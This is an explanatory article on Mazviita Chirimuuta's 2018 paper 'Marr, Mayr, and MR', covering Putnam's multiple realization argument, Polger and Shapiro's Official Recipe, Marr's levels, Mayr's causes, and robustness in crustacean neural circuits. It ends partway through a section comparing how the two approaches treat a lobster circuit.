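# Mazviita Chirimuuta's "Marr, Mayr, and MR" (2018): what functionalism should be about

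## Functionalism, multiple realization, and the ideas of Marr and Mayr

"Marr, Mayr, and MR: What functionalism should now be about" is a 2018 paper by the philosopher of neuroscience Mazviita Chirimuuta, published in *Philosophical Psychology* as part of a symposium on *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). In that book, the philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue that a famous argument for functionalism rests on much weaker evidence than most philosophers assume. Chirimuuta agrees with them that the old notion of multiple realization should be abandoned, but she wants to replace it with a new one, MR2.0, based on how biologists and neuroscientists reason about function.

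Functionalists hold that a mental state is the state it is because of what it does, whatever it is made of. For instance, tissue damage causes pain, and pain causes the belief that one is in pain, the wish for relief, and behaviour such as crying out or nursing the injury. On this view, any internal state with these causes and effects is pain.

The rival view is the identity theory, which U. T. Place, J. J. C. Smart and Herbert Feigl introduced in the mid-twentieth century. Identity theorists hold that kinds of mental state are kinds of brain state. Their stock example is that pain is the stimulation of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre (Levin 2016, in a review of *The Multiple Realization Book*). The Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017) compares this to the claim that water is H2O. "Water" and "H2O" refer to a single kind of thing, so wherever there is one there is the other.

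### Putnam's argument

In *The nature of mental states*, reprinted from a 1967 paper, Putnam (1975) treated functionalism and the identity theory as competing empirical hypotheses. He rejected the argument, made by some philosophers of the time, that the identity theory could be dismissed because a person can know she is in pain while knowing nothing about her brain. A person can also know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, even though temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. Whether pain is a brain state therefore depends on which hypothesis is more plausible given what we know about animals.

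Putnam's own hypothesis was that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He modelled an organism as a probabilistic automaton, a machine with a set of internal states and a table of rules. For each combination of internal state and sensory inputs, the table gives the probabilities of the next state and of the motor outputs. A state is defined entirely by its role in this table, so two creatures can be in the same state even if their nervous systems differ physically. Putnam added that a creature capable of pain would probably need something like preferences, some ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to its body.

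Identity theorists have a harder job, he thought. They must find a physical-chemical state that occurs in the brain of every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or mollusc, and that could not occur in the brain of any creature incapable of pain. Octopuses are molluscs, and Putnam took it as certain that they feel pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets the argument out as two premises and a conclusion, which come to this:

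1. Some kinds of mental state are multiply realizable: physically different kinds of state can each realize them.
2. A kind of mental state that different physical kinds can realize is not identical to any one of those physical kinds.
3. So some kinds of mental state are not identical to any one physical kind.

In the case of pain, the argument is that if pain is identical to some state of the human brain, and the octopus brain has no such state, then octopuses are never in pain. Anyone who thinks octopuses are sometimes in pain has to reject the identity.

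The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Putnam saw how the first could turn out to be false. Octopus and mammal eyes have virtually the same structure, though they evolved separately and from different kinds of cells, and evolution may also have produced the same physical basis for pain twice. He called this hypothesis ambitious, and still more ambitious for people who want every mental state to be a brain state. Their view would fail if even one mental state, such as hunger, had different physical bases in mammals and octopuses. He refused to take seriously the reply that the two brain states could be combined into one "either-or" state.

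David Lewis challenged the second premise in 1969, arguing that identity claims are tacitly relative to a domain. "The winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" do not conflict if one is about this week and the other about last week. In the same way, pain can be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Temperature, likewise, is mean molecular kinetic energy in a gas but something different in a solid or a plasma, and physicists still count it as a textbook reduction. But the resulting identities are less general, since they cover human pain and octopus pain separately, with no obvious account of what makes both of them pain.

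In 1974, Jerry Fodor used multiple realizability to defend the autonomy of psychology. He argued that if a psychological kind corresponds only to a long list of varied physical kinds, we cannot expect to derive the laws of psychology from those of physics.

Multiple realization occurs when physically different systems produce the same kind of state or function, and multiple realizability is the claim that this could occur. Many metaphysicians need only the possibility, so an imagined case such as a silicon Martian is enough for them. Polger and Shapiro, in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, want evidence, and the best evidence that something is possible is that it occurs. They quote the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who thinks that enough episodes of *Star Trek* settle the matter, but they side with Putnam. He was choosing between theories of what minds are, and evidence bears on that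 choice as it does on any other in science.

### The Official Recipe

Polger and Shapiro complain that philosophers have mostly relied on common sense about what is the same and what is different, and that the two sides have talked past each other as a result. Multiple realization is supposed to be a problem for the identity theory, so in a précis of *The Multiple Realization Book*, Polger and Shapiro count only the kinds of sameness and difference that would make trouble for an identity theorist. Mere variation is not enough. Two crows may have different numbers of feathers in their wings, but nobody concludes from this that wings are multiply realized.

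The book's first definition is the Basic Recipe, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: a case counts as multiple realization exactly when at least two systems perform the same function in different ways. Even this simple definition can rule out apparent cases, because systems that behave alike may not share a function. Two pupils who both answer "144" when asked for twelve times twelve behave identically, though one may be remembering and the other calculating. Putnam noted that we identify animals as hungry or in pain from their behaviour, and he took similar behaviour as a reason to suspect similar functional organization. It is a reason, but octopuses and humans lead very different lives, and Polger and Shapiro argue that the physical differences between the two species come with functional differences as well. If octopus hunger and human hunger are different psychological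 states, the difference between the brains is not evidence of multiple realization.

The Official Recipe is the refined version. It involves two kinds of thing, A and B, and two scientific classifications, S1 and S2. In the case that matters here, S1 belongs to psychology and S2 to neuroscience. There are four conditions:

1. Under S1, As and Bs belong to the same kind.
2. Under S2, they belong to different kinds.
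3. The features that separate them under S2 are among the features that unite them under S1.
4. The difference between As and Bs under S2 is distinct from the individual variation that S1 already allows within the shared kind.

The first two conditions amount to "same but different". Polger and Shapiro's phrase for the other two is "differently the same", and the third condition sounds paradoxical without an example. Theirs is the corkscrew, which Shapiro had been using since 2000. A waiter's corkscrew has a single hinged lever and a winged corkscrew has two. Both pull corks, so they are one kind by function, but they are two kinds by mechanism. The levers that make them different also enable each of them to pull a cork, so the two corkscrews are a case of multiple realization.

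Most differences between corkscrews do not amount to multiple realization. Handle colour fails the third condition because it has nothing to do with pulling corks. Handle length is relevant to pulling corks, but a slightly longer handle fails the fourth condition because individual waiter's corkscrews vary in this way. The difference between steel and aluminium fails too. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* attributes this to irrelevance, since the choice of metal does not change how the device removes the cork, while Levin's reason is that either type of corkscrew can be made of either metal. The question about minds is then whether two brains that realize the same mental state differ as a waiter's corkscrew differs from a winged one, or only as a steel corkscrew differs from an aluminium one.

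A camera eye, like the human one, focuses light through a single lens, while an insect's compound eye gathers it through many small units. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Polger and Shapiro accept in their 2016 book that the two types of eye pass the test, because they perform relevantly the same function in relevantly different ways. In 2012 they had rejected the same pair, reasoning that on a coarse description both eyes do the same thing in the same way, while on a fine description they respond to different ranges and peaks of the light spectrum, and so are "differently different". The wording of the fourth condition had also changed. In 2012 the difference between the realizers had to be *greater than* the individual differences, and by 2016 it had only to be *distinct from* them. It counts in their favour that they changed their minds about a case that did not help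 them. Still, the reversal suggests that a good deal depends on how one describes the function before applying the recipe.

Defenders of multiple realization most like to cite the rewired ferrets. Early in the animals' development, experimenters redirected the nerve fibres from the retina so that visual signals went to the auditory cortex. The ferrets could see, apparently with the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. Polger and Shapiro answer first that the rewired animals did markedly worse than normally wired controls on tests of visual discrimination, so their visual function was not the same and there is no sameness to explain. Their second answer, which Levin reports, is that how closely the ferrets' vision approached normal vision depended on how far the cells of the auditory cortex had rearranged themselves to resemble visual cortex. Where function was restored, then,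 the tissue was less different than it looked.

The same two-sided argument applies to birds, which hear about as well as mammals do but have no neocortex, the layered sheet in which mammals process sound. Birds instead have clusters of cells in a structure called the dorsal ventricular ridge. Polger and Shapiro (2017), in *Bird Brains*, challenge this apparent textbook case of multiple realization with the work of the neuroscientist Harvey Karten, who concluded in the 1960s that the two structures have similar types of neurons with similar connections. Later work supports his further conjecture that both structures descend from a common ancestral one. If the working parts of a brain are its neurons and circuits, then layers and clusters are just different arrangements of those parts, and birds and mammals hear by the same kind of mechanism. Polger and Shapiro rightly call this conclusion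 provisional, since it depends on Karten's being right about which anatomical facts matter.

Some cases are harder to treat this way. Sea slugs, mice and humans all have memory, but everyone agrees that their nervous systems differ. Polger and Shapiro respond by splitting the kind. They treat "memory" as a loose heading for several distinct psychological states, so that the physical differences line up with psychological ones. They say that scientists already do this, for good empirical reasons. They do not deny that multiple realization happens, but they claim that it is rarer than functionalists need it to be, and that the best overall model of mind and brain makes substantial use of identities.

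This is a strong position. It requires data for an argument that many philosophers had treated as settled, and case after case looks worse on inspection. But it also has weaknesses. Levin finds the recipe plausible but worries that it makes identities too easy to establish. If rewired auditory cortex counts as the same kind of neural state as visual cortex because its cells are arranged similarly, then the arrangement is what makes them the same, and one could equally describe this as one organization in two different tissues, which is what a functionalist would have said all along. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* accepts the recipe, with a modified account of realization, and concludes that cases are not hard to find when one looks across biology.

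Kenneth Aizawa raised a different problem in an online exchange with Polger and Shapiro. He argued that the ferrets are an unrepresentative example, because ferrets did not evolve to cope with having their optic fibres rerouted. He thought a better example was the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which keeps the image on the retina steady while the head moves. As a child's head grows, the reflex has to keep adjusting to do the same job, and there must have been strong selection for getting this right. Polger and Shapiro answered that this kind of variation is not multiple realization, because multiple realization is supposed to block reduction and nobody has thought that this variation does. Their answer follows from their view of what multiple realization is supposed to do, but it will not satisfy anyone who finds such cases interesting for some other reason.

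Chirimuuta was an unlikely person to make this complaint. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* cites her 2014 work, alongside Polger and Shapiro's, among the recent doubts about how widespread multiple realization is. The title of her 2018 paper refers to Marr and Mayr, two scientists whose ideas about function owe little to the debate over octopus pain.

### Marr's cash register

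David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, complained that researchers in his field had learned a great deal about single neurons but could not say what all those neurons were for. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that understanding an information-processing system requires understanding it at three levels, which he introduced using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The top one is the computational level, which concerns what the device does and why. What it does is addition: it takes pairs of numbers to single numbers, so that 3 and 4 give 7. This is true whether one writes the numbers in Arabic, Roman or binary notation. As for why it adds and does not, say, multiply, Marr's answer lies in what shoppers think fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which the goods reach the cashier should not change the bill, and neither should sorting them into two piles and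 paying for each separately. Someone who buys an item and returns it for a refund should end up having spent nothing. Marr says that these constraints define addition. (Strictly speaking, other operations satisfy them too, but multiplication does not: a register that multiplied prices would give away the whole basket as soon as it contained one free item.)

The second level is the representation and the algorithm. The register might use Arabic numerals and add the rightmost digits first, carrying as needed, or it might use binary, which would call for different steps. The third level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors, and Marr mentions a machine made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays unbeatable noughts and crosses by a standard method. The levels are only loosely connected, since different algorithms can carry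 out the same computation and different hardware can run the same algorithm. The framework therefore allows something like multiple realization both between the first and second levels and between the second and third.

At Marr's top level, the word "function" has two senses. It can mean a mathematical mapping from inputs to outputs, or it can mean what something is useful for, as when we speak of the function of a pump. Chirimuuta draws this distinction explicitly when discussing Marr in a later paper, *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* (2022). Some of Marr's interpreters have lost sight of the second sense. The philosopher Frances Egan takes the computational level to consist of the mathematical specification alone. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, object that this leaves out the "why". Marr's text supports their objection, since he calls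 the question of why the cash register adds "the other half" of this level of explanation.

Their main example is stereo vision. The brain has to work out which point in the left eye's image belongs with which point in the right eye's. With four points in each image, there are sixteen possible pairings, and only four are correct. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio proposed that the visual system looks for a matching that obeys two rules. Each point has at most one partner, and the offset between partners, which indicates depth, changes smoothly almost everywhere across the image. This mapping works because of two facts about the world outside the head. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and most objects have fairly smooth surfaces. In a world of spiky objects, a brain could perform the same computation, but it would be useless for seeing depth.

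Putnam's table of transitions describes function in something close to the first sense. One could fill in every probability without explaining what any of the states is good for. Polger and Shapiro's treatment of computation also fits the first sense better. They hold that many so-called computational explanations are precise descriptions of the task that needs explaining, and so don't threaten the identity theory. That is reasonable as an account of the mapping, but it accounts less well for the other half of Marr's top level, where the theorist explains why this computation suits the creature's surroundings.

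### Mayr's warbler

Biologists had their own version of the question "why?" well before Marr. Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, thought that his colleagues kept quarrelling over causes because they were asking different questions without noticing. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) used the example of why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire set off south on the night of 25 August.

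He gave four answers and regarded all of them as legitimate. The warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Unlike the screech owl nesting next to it, it has inherited a constitution, shaped over the evolutionary history of its species, that makes it migrate in response to the right cues. The days had grown short enough to make it ready to migrate. A mass of cold air came through that night with a north wind. Shortening days and cold air, acting on the bird's physiology, are the *proximate* causes, which explain how the trait works in the individual bird. Winter starvation and the inherited constitution are the *ultimate* causes, which explain why there are birds with that trait at all. Mayr insisted that a complete understanding needs both. Even a perfect account of how day length acts on a warbler's body would leave out the fact that migrating keeps the bird from starving.

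Mayr's vocabulary can confuse readers who come to it from philosophy. He calls the study of proximate causes, which answers "How?", "functional biology". When Chirimuuta writes about functional thinking, she means explaining a part or process of a living system by what it is for, which in Mayr's scheme belongs with the ultimate causes. Mayr himself was wary of "what for?". He wrote that the evolutionary biologist's "why?" means "how come?", a question about history, and history has no purposes. A migrating bird can act purposefully, because natural selection has favoured genetic programs for behaviour that keeps birds alive. Marr's "why?" is different again. It concerns only whether a computation suits its task, so one can answer it even for a cash register, which has no evolutionary history.

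## Chirimuuta's argument for a new notion of multiple realization

Chirimuuta's quarrel with Polger and Shapiro begins with the corkscrew. They promise to defer to scientists about which things are the same and which are different, yet they lean on a kitchen gadget when they state and defend the conditions of the Official Recipe. They do discuss real neuroscience, but mostly to debunk supposed cases of multiple realization with an analysis they already have in hand. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, her argument comes to this:

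1. Polger and Shapiro are right that the philosophers' old notion of multiple realization, MR1.0, needs replacing.
2. The replacement, MR2.0, should come from functional thinking in the life sciences and not from toy examples such as corkscrews.
3. Three areas of the life sciences can supply it: evolutionary explanation, reverse engineering and the study of robustness.
4. Classifying things by function captures regularities that are not apparent in a finer-grained physical, chemical or neuroanatomical description. This shows the limits of purely reductive research in biology and neuroscience.
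5. The Official Recipe would probably exclude many cases of robustness, so it may be "missing something interesting about the organization of living systems".

This summary describes MR2.0 by the three areas it draws on and doesn't give a list of conditions comparable to the recipe's four. The argument therefore depends mostly on what those areas contribute.

The complaint about corkscrews matters because they differ from organisms in a way that affects the definition. If one lever of a winged corkscrew bends, the other doesn't change to compensate, whereas nervous systems make such adjustments all the time. Without this difference the complaint would be minor, since philosophers often build a definition on a simple example and then try it on harder ones. Boone (2019), in *Functional Robustness*, a Pittsburgh dissertation with Chirimuuta on its committee, has a similar complaint. He thinks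 that corkscrews, together with very general descriptions of mental functions, led Polger and Shapiro to identify functions too readily with the mechanisms that perform them.

### Evolutionary explanation

From Mayr, Chirimuuta takes the idea that an ultimate explanation is a necessary complement to a proximate one, and that nothing can replace it.

This could lead to multiple realization, because natural selection favours a trait for its effects, and more than one mechanism may produce the same effect. Boone says of both organisms and engineered devices that, because the pressure is for effects, a system's output has to be stable, but the way it produces that output can vary. Suppose that one population of warblers timed its departure by the length of the day and another by the temperature. The proximate explanations would differ, but both populations would leave because they would otherwise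 starve.

In their book, Polger and Shapiro had already rejected an argument from convergence, which treats the independent evolution of similar psychological states as evidence that multiple realization is common. An appeal to Mayr is different because it concerns the kind of explanation biologists need and does not depend on how often convergence happens.

MR2.0 still leaves the problem of how finely to describe a function. Avoiding starvation in winter explains why some animals migrate and why others hibernate, but these are different behaviours. In Boone's example, insect and human hearts have the same function on a coarse description, because both pump nutrient fluids. If the description includes carrying oxygen through closed vessels, it still fits fish hearts but not insect hearts. If it also covers how the blood picks up its oxygen, it no longer fits fish hearts, because blood passes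 through a fish's heart once per circuit and a human's twice. Boone's remedy, which he takes from the philosopher Robert Cummins, is to assign a function only relative to an analysis of some larger system, such as a particular type of circulation. Any version of MR2.0 will need something like this to avoid the difficulty that Polger and Shapiro had with the two kinds of eye.

### Reverse engineering and Marr's "why"

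In reverse engineering, a researcher assumes that part of the nervous system has a certain function, then works out how its physical components perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Mayr when it describes the evolutionary part of Chirimuuta's argument but does not name Marr here. Her title suggests the connection, though, and the method is close to Marr's, since he wanted researchers to settle what a system computes, and why, before they looked for the algorithm and the hardware.

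Marr's account of how the visual system detects edges illustrates this. The retina registers light intensities as a two-dimensional array, *I*. Marr proposed that early vision blurs this array with a bell-shaped function, *G*, and takes the second derivative, which gives ∇²*G* ∗ *I*. Brightness changes most steeply where the second derivative passes through zero, so these zeros mark the sharp changes in the image. This computation is the "what". Marr held that the zeros could not yet be called edges, because an edge is partly a physical thing, such as the boundary of an object. The "why" supplies the connection to the physical world. In our world, sharp changes in brightness come from surface boundaries and from changes in reflectance or lighting, so a system that finds the zeros will usually find something real.

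According to Shagrir and Bechtel, such facts about the environment help researchers discover which function the brain computes, which on Marr's approach would be practically impossible to determine from the neurons alone. These facts also explain why computing that function, rather than another, accomplishes the task. The computation need not be optimal for this explanation to apply, since even a rough rule of thumb works only because it tracks something in the world.

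This leaves room for multiple realization, because the task is conceptually independent of what performs it. Finding edges would still be a task for a visual system even if our brains turned out to do it by another method. In practice the task is less independent, because researchers often revise their description of it while they study the mechanism, as Shagrir and Bechtel point out. For example, geneticists first asked how genes produce an organism's traits, but George Beadle and Edward Tatum's research led them to describe genes as producing enzymes instead. If this happens often, what looked like one function with two mechanisms may turn out to be two functions, as Polger and Shapiro say of memory in sea slugs and humans.

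Marr's question about fit and Mayr's question about history often have overlapping answers, because the fact that makes a computation useful today may also have led natural selection to favour it. But the answers can differ. If an animal whose ancestors evolved among smooth surfaces were moved to a world of spiky ones, the evolutionary explanation of its depth perception would be unchanged, but Marr's explanation would immediately fail.

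One could argue that Marr's question depends on Mayr's. Whether a computation suits its task depends on what the task is, and evolutionary history may determine that. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but on the "selected effects" account of function, its function is to pump blood because pumping helped the animal's ancestors survive. If the functions of brain parts are determined in the same way, anyone who uses Marr's top level is assuming something about evolutionary history.

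This argument depends on the selected effects account of function, which has rivals. *Rethinking Functions*, a post on The Brains Blog, argues that a trait's function is its regular contribution to the organism's biological goals, such as survival, reproduction and development. It allows that selection helps to explain how functions evolve and become stable, but holds that one can say what a trait is for without knowing its history. Griffiths, in *Function, Homology and Character Individuation*, argues that much functional language in biology refers simply to what a part actually does, and that biology would be impossible otherwise. His second claim seems right, since William Harvey worked out what the heart does more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. Marr's "why" requires some account of what a system is for, but that account doesn't have to be historical.

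Chirimuuta's title pairs two ways of thinking about function that can differ on which things share a function. *Functional Kinds in the Special Sciences* (2020) introduces multiply realizable properties as those defined by "some purpose, capacity, or contribution they make to some end", and these alternatives don't always pick out the same cases. A device with no ancestors can have the same function as an eye if sharing a function means sharing a fit between computation and task, but not if it requires a history of selection. MR2.0 can draw on both ideas, but anyone who applies it has to say which one they are using to classify cases.

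Griffiths also raises a difficulty for the whole project by denying that biologists mainly identify the parts of organisms by their selected functions. He points to the large literature on homology, or sameness by common descent. A bat's wing and a human arm are the same structure in this sense, although only the wing is for flying. Karten's work on bird brains, which Polger and Shapiro use against multiple realization, also relies partly on common descent. This would be a serious objection if Chirimuuta needed functional classification to be the most basic kind in biology, but her claim about regularities requires only that biologists sometimes classify by function and learn something by doing so.

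### Robustness and the fourth condition

The study of robustness gives the best evidence that they do. A system is robust when it keeps its function despite changes in its lower-level mechanisms. Boone describes in detail some of the clearest examples, which come from the nervous systems of lobsters and their relatives. A neuron can work properly for decades, though the proteins that give it its electrical properties last only minutes to weeks before the cell replaces them. These proteins include the ion channels, which let charged particles in and out. Experimenters have found that the density of a given channel can vary many-fold while the neuron's electrical behaviour stays very similar.

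Whole circuits show the same pattern. In crustaceans, one network within a group of about 30 neurons produces a three-phase rhythm that moves food through part of the gut. In 2004, Astrid Prinz and colleagues built a simplified model of this network with three neurons and ran it with more than 20 million combinations of cell properties and connection strengths. More than 4 million of these produced the three-phase rhythm, and just under half a million produced rhythms within the range recorded from real lobsters. The successful combinations included every cell-property value the team had tried and almost every connection strength, so no single component determined the rhythm.

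These results help with a dilemma that Shapiro posed in 2000 for defenders of multiple realization. If the difference between two mechanisms doesn't affect how they perform their function, like the colour of a corkscrew, then they are not two ways of performing it. If it does, the mechanisms seem to belong to different kinds, and there is no shared kind left to be multiply realized. Boone replies that a difference can matter causally and still leave the function intact, because other differences compensate for it. He compares two settings of the model that produce nearly identical rhythms. A potassium conductance in one neuron is high in the first setting and zero in the second. Reducing only that conductance to zero in the first setting would wreck the rhythm. The second setting works without the conductance because its other values are different too.

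Chirimuuta argues that the Official Recipe would probably rule out many cases like this. According to the encyclopedia, the problem lies in the fourth condition, the part of the "differently the same" requirement that discounts individual variation. Polger and Shapiro's treatment of human colour vision shows how strict this condition is. Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett had argued that colour vision is multiply realized because the light-sensitive proteins in the eye's cone cells vary from person to person. Polger and Shapiro replied that this variation does not count because it is normal among people with normal colour vision. The same reply applies to the lobsters, since differences in channel density between animals, or in one animal from month to month, are also individual variation. The better an organism copes with variation in its parts, the more of that variation will look ordinary,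 and the less of it will count as multiple realization under the recipe.

According to the encyclopedia, Chirimuuta compares this with the way Polger and Shapiro dismissed the rewired ferrets. The comparison is limited because the ferrets saw worse than normal animals, which let Polger and Shapiro say that the function had changed. They cannot say this of a circuit whose rhythm stays within the normal range for its species. Excluding such a circuit has to depend on the status of the variation, and the recipe is most open to challenge on this point.

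The reason Polger and Shapiro gave Aizawa for the exclusion was that nobody had thought such variation an obstacle to reduction. But at least two philosophers seem to have thought it was. In 1993, Ronald Endicott argued that the brain can support the same function with different structures, whether because of injury, development or changing demands, and he used this as evidence against identifying psychological kinds with neural ones. That same year, Terence Horgan suggested that mental states might be multiply realized even within one person at one moment. Both regarded variation within a single nervous system as the more radical form of multiple realization.

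An identity theorist can still reply that all of the successful settings belong to one kind of circuit, and that the rhythm is simply what this kind of circuit does. But roughly four in five of the combinations that Prinz's team tried did not produce the rhythm, although they were settings of the same three model neurons, so being that kind of circuit is not enough. The obvious difference is that the successful settings produce the rhythm, which is a functional description. Physiologists may find a rule about how the conductances must balance one another, which would provide a physical description too, but they would be looking for that rule because they had first sorted the settings by what they do.

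The lobster case illustrates Chirimuuta's claim about regularities well, and it helps answer an objection that Colin Klein raised in 2008 to multiply realized kinds. Some steel and some glass are brittle, but little of what materials scientists discover about brittle steel is true of brittle glass. Klein concluded that such kinds are scientifically unproductive, because a genuine scientific kind should allow one to generalize from some of its members to the rest. In the lobster's case, the functional kind supports such generalizations better than the physical details do. Someone who has studied ten lobsters can predict that the eleventh will have the three-phase rhythm, but would be unwise to predict its channel densities. This supports a narrower notion of multiple realization, which applies first of all within a species. It doesn't answer Klein's objection for pain in octopuses and humans,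 where the systems differ much more and nobody has a comparable set of measurements.

### Engineering ideas and living brains

In an earlier article on robustness, Chirimuuta took a mixed view of engineering concepts in neuroscience, rather than seeking simply to replace the abstract functions of engineers and computer scientists with the purposes of living things. In that article, *Crash Testing an Engineering Framework in Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta 2016, published in *Philosophy of Science* in 2017), she notes that many ideas about robustness, such as redundancy and fail-safes, came from engineering. She argues that they help neuroscientists define robustness in a testable way, form hypotheses about what produces it, and measure it. But she also thinks that brains differ from engineered artefacts in ways that raise real questions about whether the framework applies. She concludes that neuroscientists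 who use these concepts are idealizing, that is, deliberately simplifying.

The distinction between redundancy and compensation shows why this matters for multiple realization. An engine with a spare carburettor is robust, but the spare does the same thing in the same way as the original, so on Boone's account it is not a second realization. He is interested in cases where many parts change what they contribute. He compares this to an engine responding to a broken carburettor by turning itself into a diesel. Neuroscientists who thought of robustness only in terms of spare parts would miss the cases that make it relevant to functionalism. But engineers do have closer analogies. An autopilot holds a plane on course by continually adjusting its controls, and Boone thinks that feedback of this kind often explains robustness in organisms too. The engineering framework is therefore not wrong from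 the start, and calling it an idealization seems about right.

Reverse engineering is one of the three sources of MR2.0, so the 2018 argument can hardly be a rejection of engineering ideas. Chirimuuta also accepted abstract computational explanation at the time. In another 2018 paper, whose abstract is on PhilArchive, she argued that some explanations in computational neuroscience are not causal. Her examples were efficient coding explanations, which account for a neuron's responses by showing that they are an efficient way of carrying information. Such explanations answer something very like Marr's "why". Her later work is more critical of comparisons between brains and machines, but in 2018 she contrasted functions as philosophers imagine them with functions as life scientists, including computational neuroscientists, investigate them.

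## The reply from Polger and Shapiro, and how others used the paper

Polger and Shapiro answered Chirimuuta in "Responses to Critics" (2018), their contribution to the symposium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they focused on her claim that functional classifications capture regularities that finer-grained descriptions miss, and they thought she could have meant either of two things.

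Chirimuuta may be defending pluralism about explanation, the view that different sciences can legitimately explain the same thing in different ways. Polger and Shapiro are pluralists too, so they would not disagree with her. Or she may hold what they call the Essential Autonomy Thesis, on which higher-level regularities are "somehow invisible" to anyone who works at the lower level, and only a special science such as psychology has the vocabulary to capture them. In that case MR2.0 looks much like MR1.0, which Fodor used to defend this sort of autonomy and which Chirimuuta has already agreed to give up.

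Polger and Shapiro defend their pluralism in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*. They hold that an explanation can be justified without being irreducible, so there may be more kinds of explanation than kinds of thing. For this point, their book relies on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which a cause is whatever makes a difference to the effect. A neuroscientist can cite a neural cause of someone's behaviour and a psychologist can cite a mental one, and both can be right. An identity theorist can therefore keep psychology as a science in its own right without appealing to multiple realization.

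### What a functional model shows

Polger and Shapiro also argue that being able to model a system functionally doesn't show that the system is multiply realizable, even if biologists and neuroscientists need functional models. They develop this point at length in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* (2023), where they separate two senses of "abstract". A Turing machine with unlimited memory is a mathematical object, and no physical thing has all its properties. A description of a brain is abstract in a different sense, because it leaves out detail, which changes nothing about the brain. Calling water "the stuff that fills the oceans", for example, doesn't make it multiply realizable.

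Polger and Shapiro apply this to Fodor's favourite example, Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good. Fodor thought exchanges of money had nothing physical in common, since people have paid with wampum, dollar bills and cheques. They answer that the law began with coins that lost metal through wear or shaving. People spent the light coins and saved the heavy ones. So the law can be very general and still depend on the physical condition of the money.

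This is a good warning against treating how often biologists talk about function as evidence of how often functions have several realizers. It has less force against the evidence from robustness, which researchers gather by changing the physical details and checking whether the function persists.

Another passage in the 2023 paper bears on MR2.0, although Polger and Shapiro don't cite Chirimuuta's 2018 paper there. They consider computational functionalism the best hope for multiple realization, because it specifies the least about what a system is made of. A teleological account defines pain by what it evolved to do, and they argue that it would be hard to tell the whole evolutionary story without mentioning the organism's physical structure. If they are right, Chirimuuta's move from computation towards biological purpose makes multiple realization harder to defend. But a classification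 doesn't need the whole story. A biologist can count both bat and bird wings as wings for flying, even though the history of flight involves stretched skin in bats and feathers in birds.

### An answer to the dilemma

Chirimuuta's position allows the following answer, though she did not give it herself. She could say that multiple realization can matter even if it doesn't make psychology autonomous. If an organism maintains a function while its mechanisms change, that is a fact about the organism, however anyone explains it. MR2.0 would then be a stronger claim than pluralism. It would still be weaker than the Essential Autonomy Thesis, because a physiologist might explain in entirely physical terms how the organism compensates. Her stated target was "purely reductive research agendas", and such an agenda can fail in practice even if a physical explanation exists. This might happen with the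 lobster circuit if nobody sorted the settings by function first.

Other philosophers have defended something like this combination. In *Multiple Realisation Explained*, Franklin argues against Polger and Shapiro that multiple realization is commonplace, and uses electrical conductors as a simple example. He thinks reductive explanations can account for it if they follow a special strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aizawa and Gillett find "massive multiple realization" at every level from the proteins in neurons to social interactions. They use research on vision to argue that this gives psychologists no reason to ignore neuroscience.

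With this answer, MR2.0 would no longer refute the identity theory by itself. Polger and Shapiro could tell Chirimuuta, as they told Aizawa, that the debate wasn't about variation that doesn't block reduction. She could accept that, since she asks in her title what functionalism should *now* be about. Part of the disagreement is then over which question to ask, and the two sides may agree on many of the facts.

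### Booth and Couch

Two other contributors to the symposium, Danny Booth and Mark Couch, thought that Polger and Shapiro defer too much to scientists' classifications. Booth pointed out that many scientists think it is up to philosophers to say what makes two mental states the same. Others define a mental state by behaviour in a particular experiment, but Polger and Shapiro reject that kind of sameness. Booth also doubted that their theory still differs much from traditional functionalism, since functionalists can adopt the same account of causal explanation.

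Couch noted that scientists in a single field disagree about how to classify things. He also found two ideas of "relevant difference" in the book. In one, we look to the sciences to learn which differences between realizers matter. In the other, a difference matters if it helps explain how the function comes about, regardless of what scientists say.

Polger and Shapiro replied that a science's classifications are the best evidence of what that science takes to exist. Scientists can get these classifications wrong, but that is a problem with evidence in general, not with Polger and Shapiro's account of multiple realization. This reply answers Couch's worry about disagreement better than it answers Booth's. Classifications that scientists disagree about can still be evidence, but a scientist who returns the question unanswered hasn't provided any.

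Chirimuuta complained that the book gives too little attention to scientific practice. The encyclopedia describes the two criticisms as opposed, but a critic could make both. Scientists' official categories may be a poor guide to function even when their daily work is a good guide, because an experimenter can rely on a functional grouping for years without adding it to a taxonomy.

### One circuit, two standards

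The lobster circuit from the study of robustness illustrates how far the two approaches differ. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled the circuit with three neurons and seven connections. They used five versions of each of two neurons and six versions of the third. Four of the connections could take five strengths and three could take six, from zero up to a level that almost completely controls the receiving cell. Combining all of these options gives 5⁶ × 6⁴, or 20,250,000, circuits.

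Of these, 4,047,375 (20%) produced the three-phase rhythm, and 452,516 (2.2%) also fell within the range found in 99 real lobsters on all fifteen of the team's measures, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst.

Under the Official Recipe, two of these successful circuits must first belong to the same functional kind. They seem to, since both produce the normal rhythm. But a real circuit also produces other rhythms when certain chemicals act on it. Prinz and colleagues note that fewer models might work if they also had to respond properly to these chemicals. Two circuits that match under ordinary conditions might therefore differ in function.

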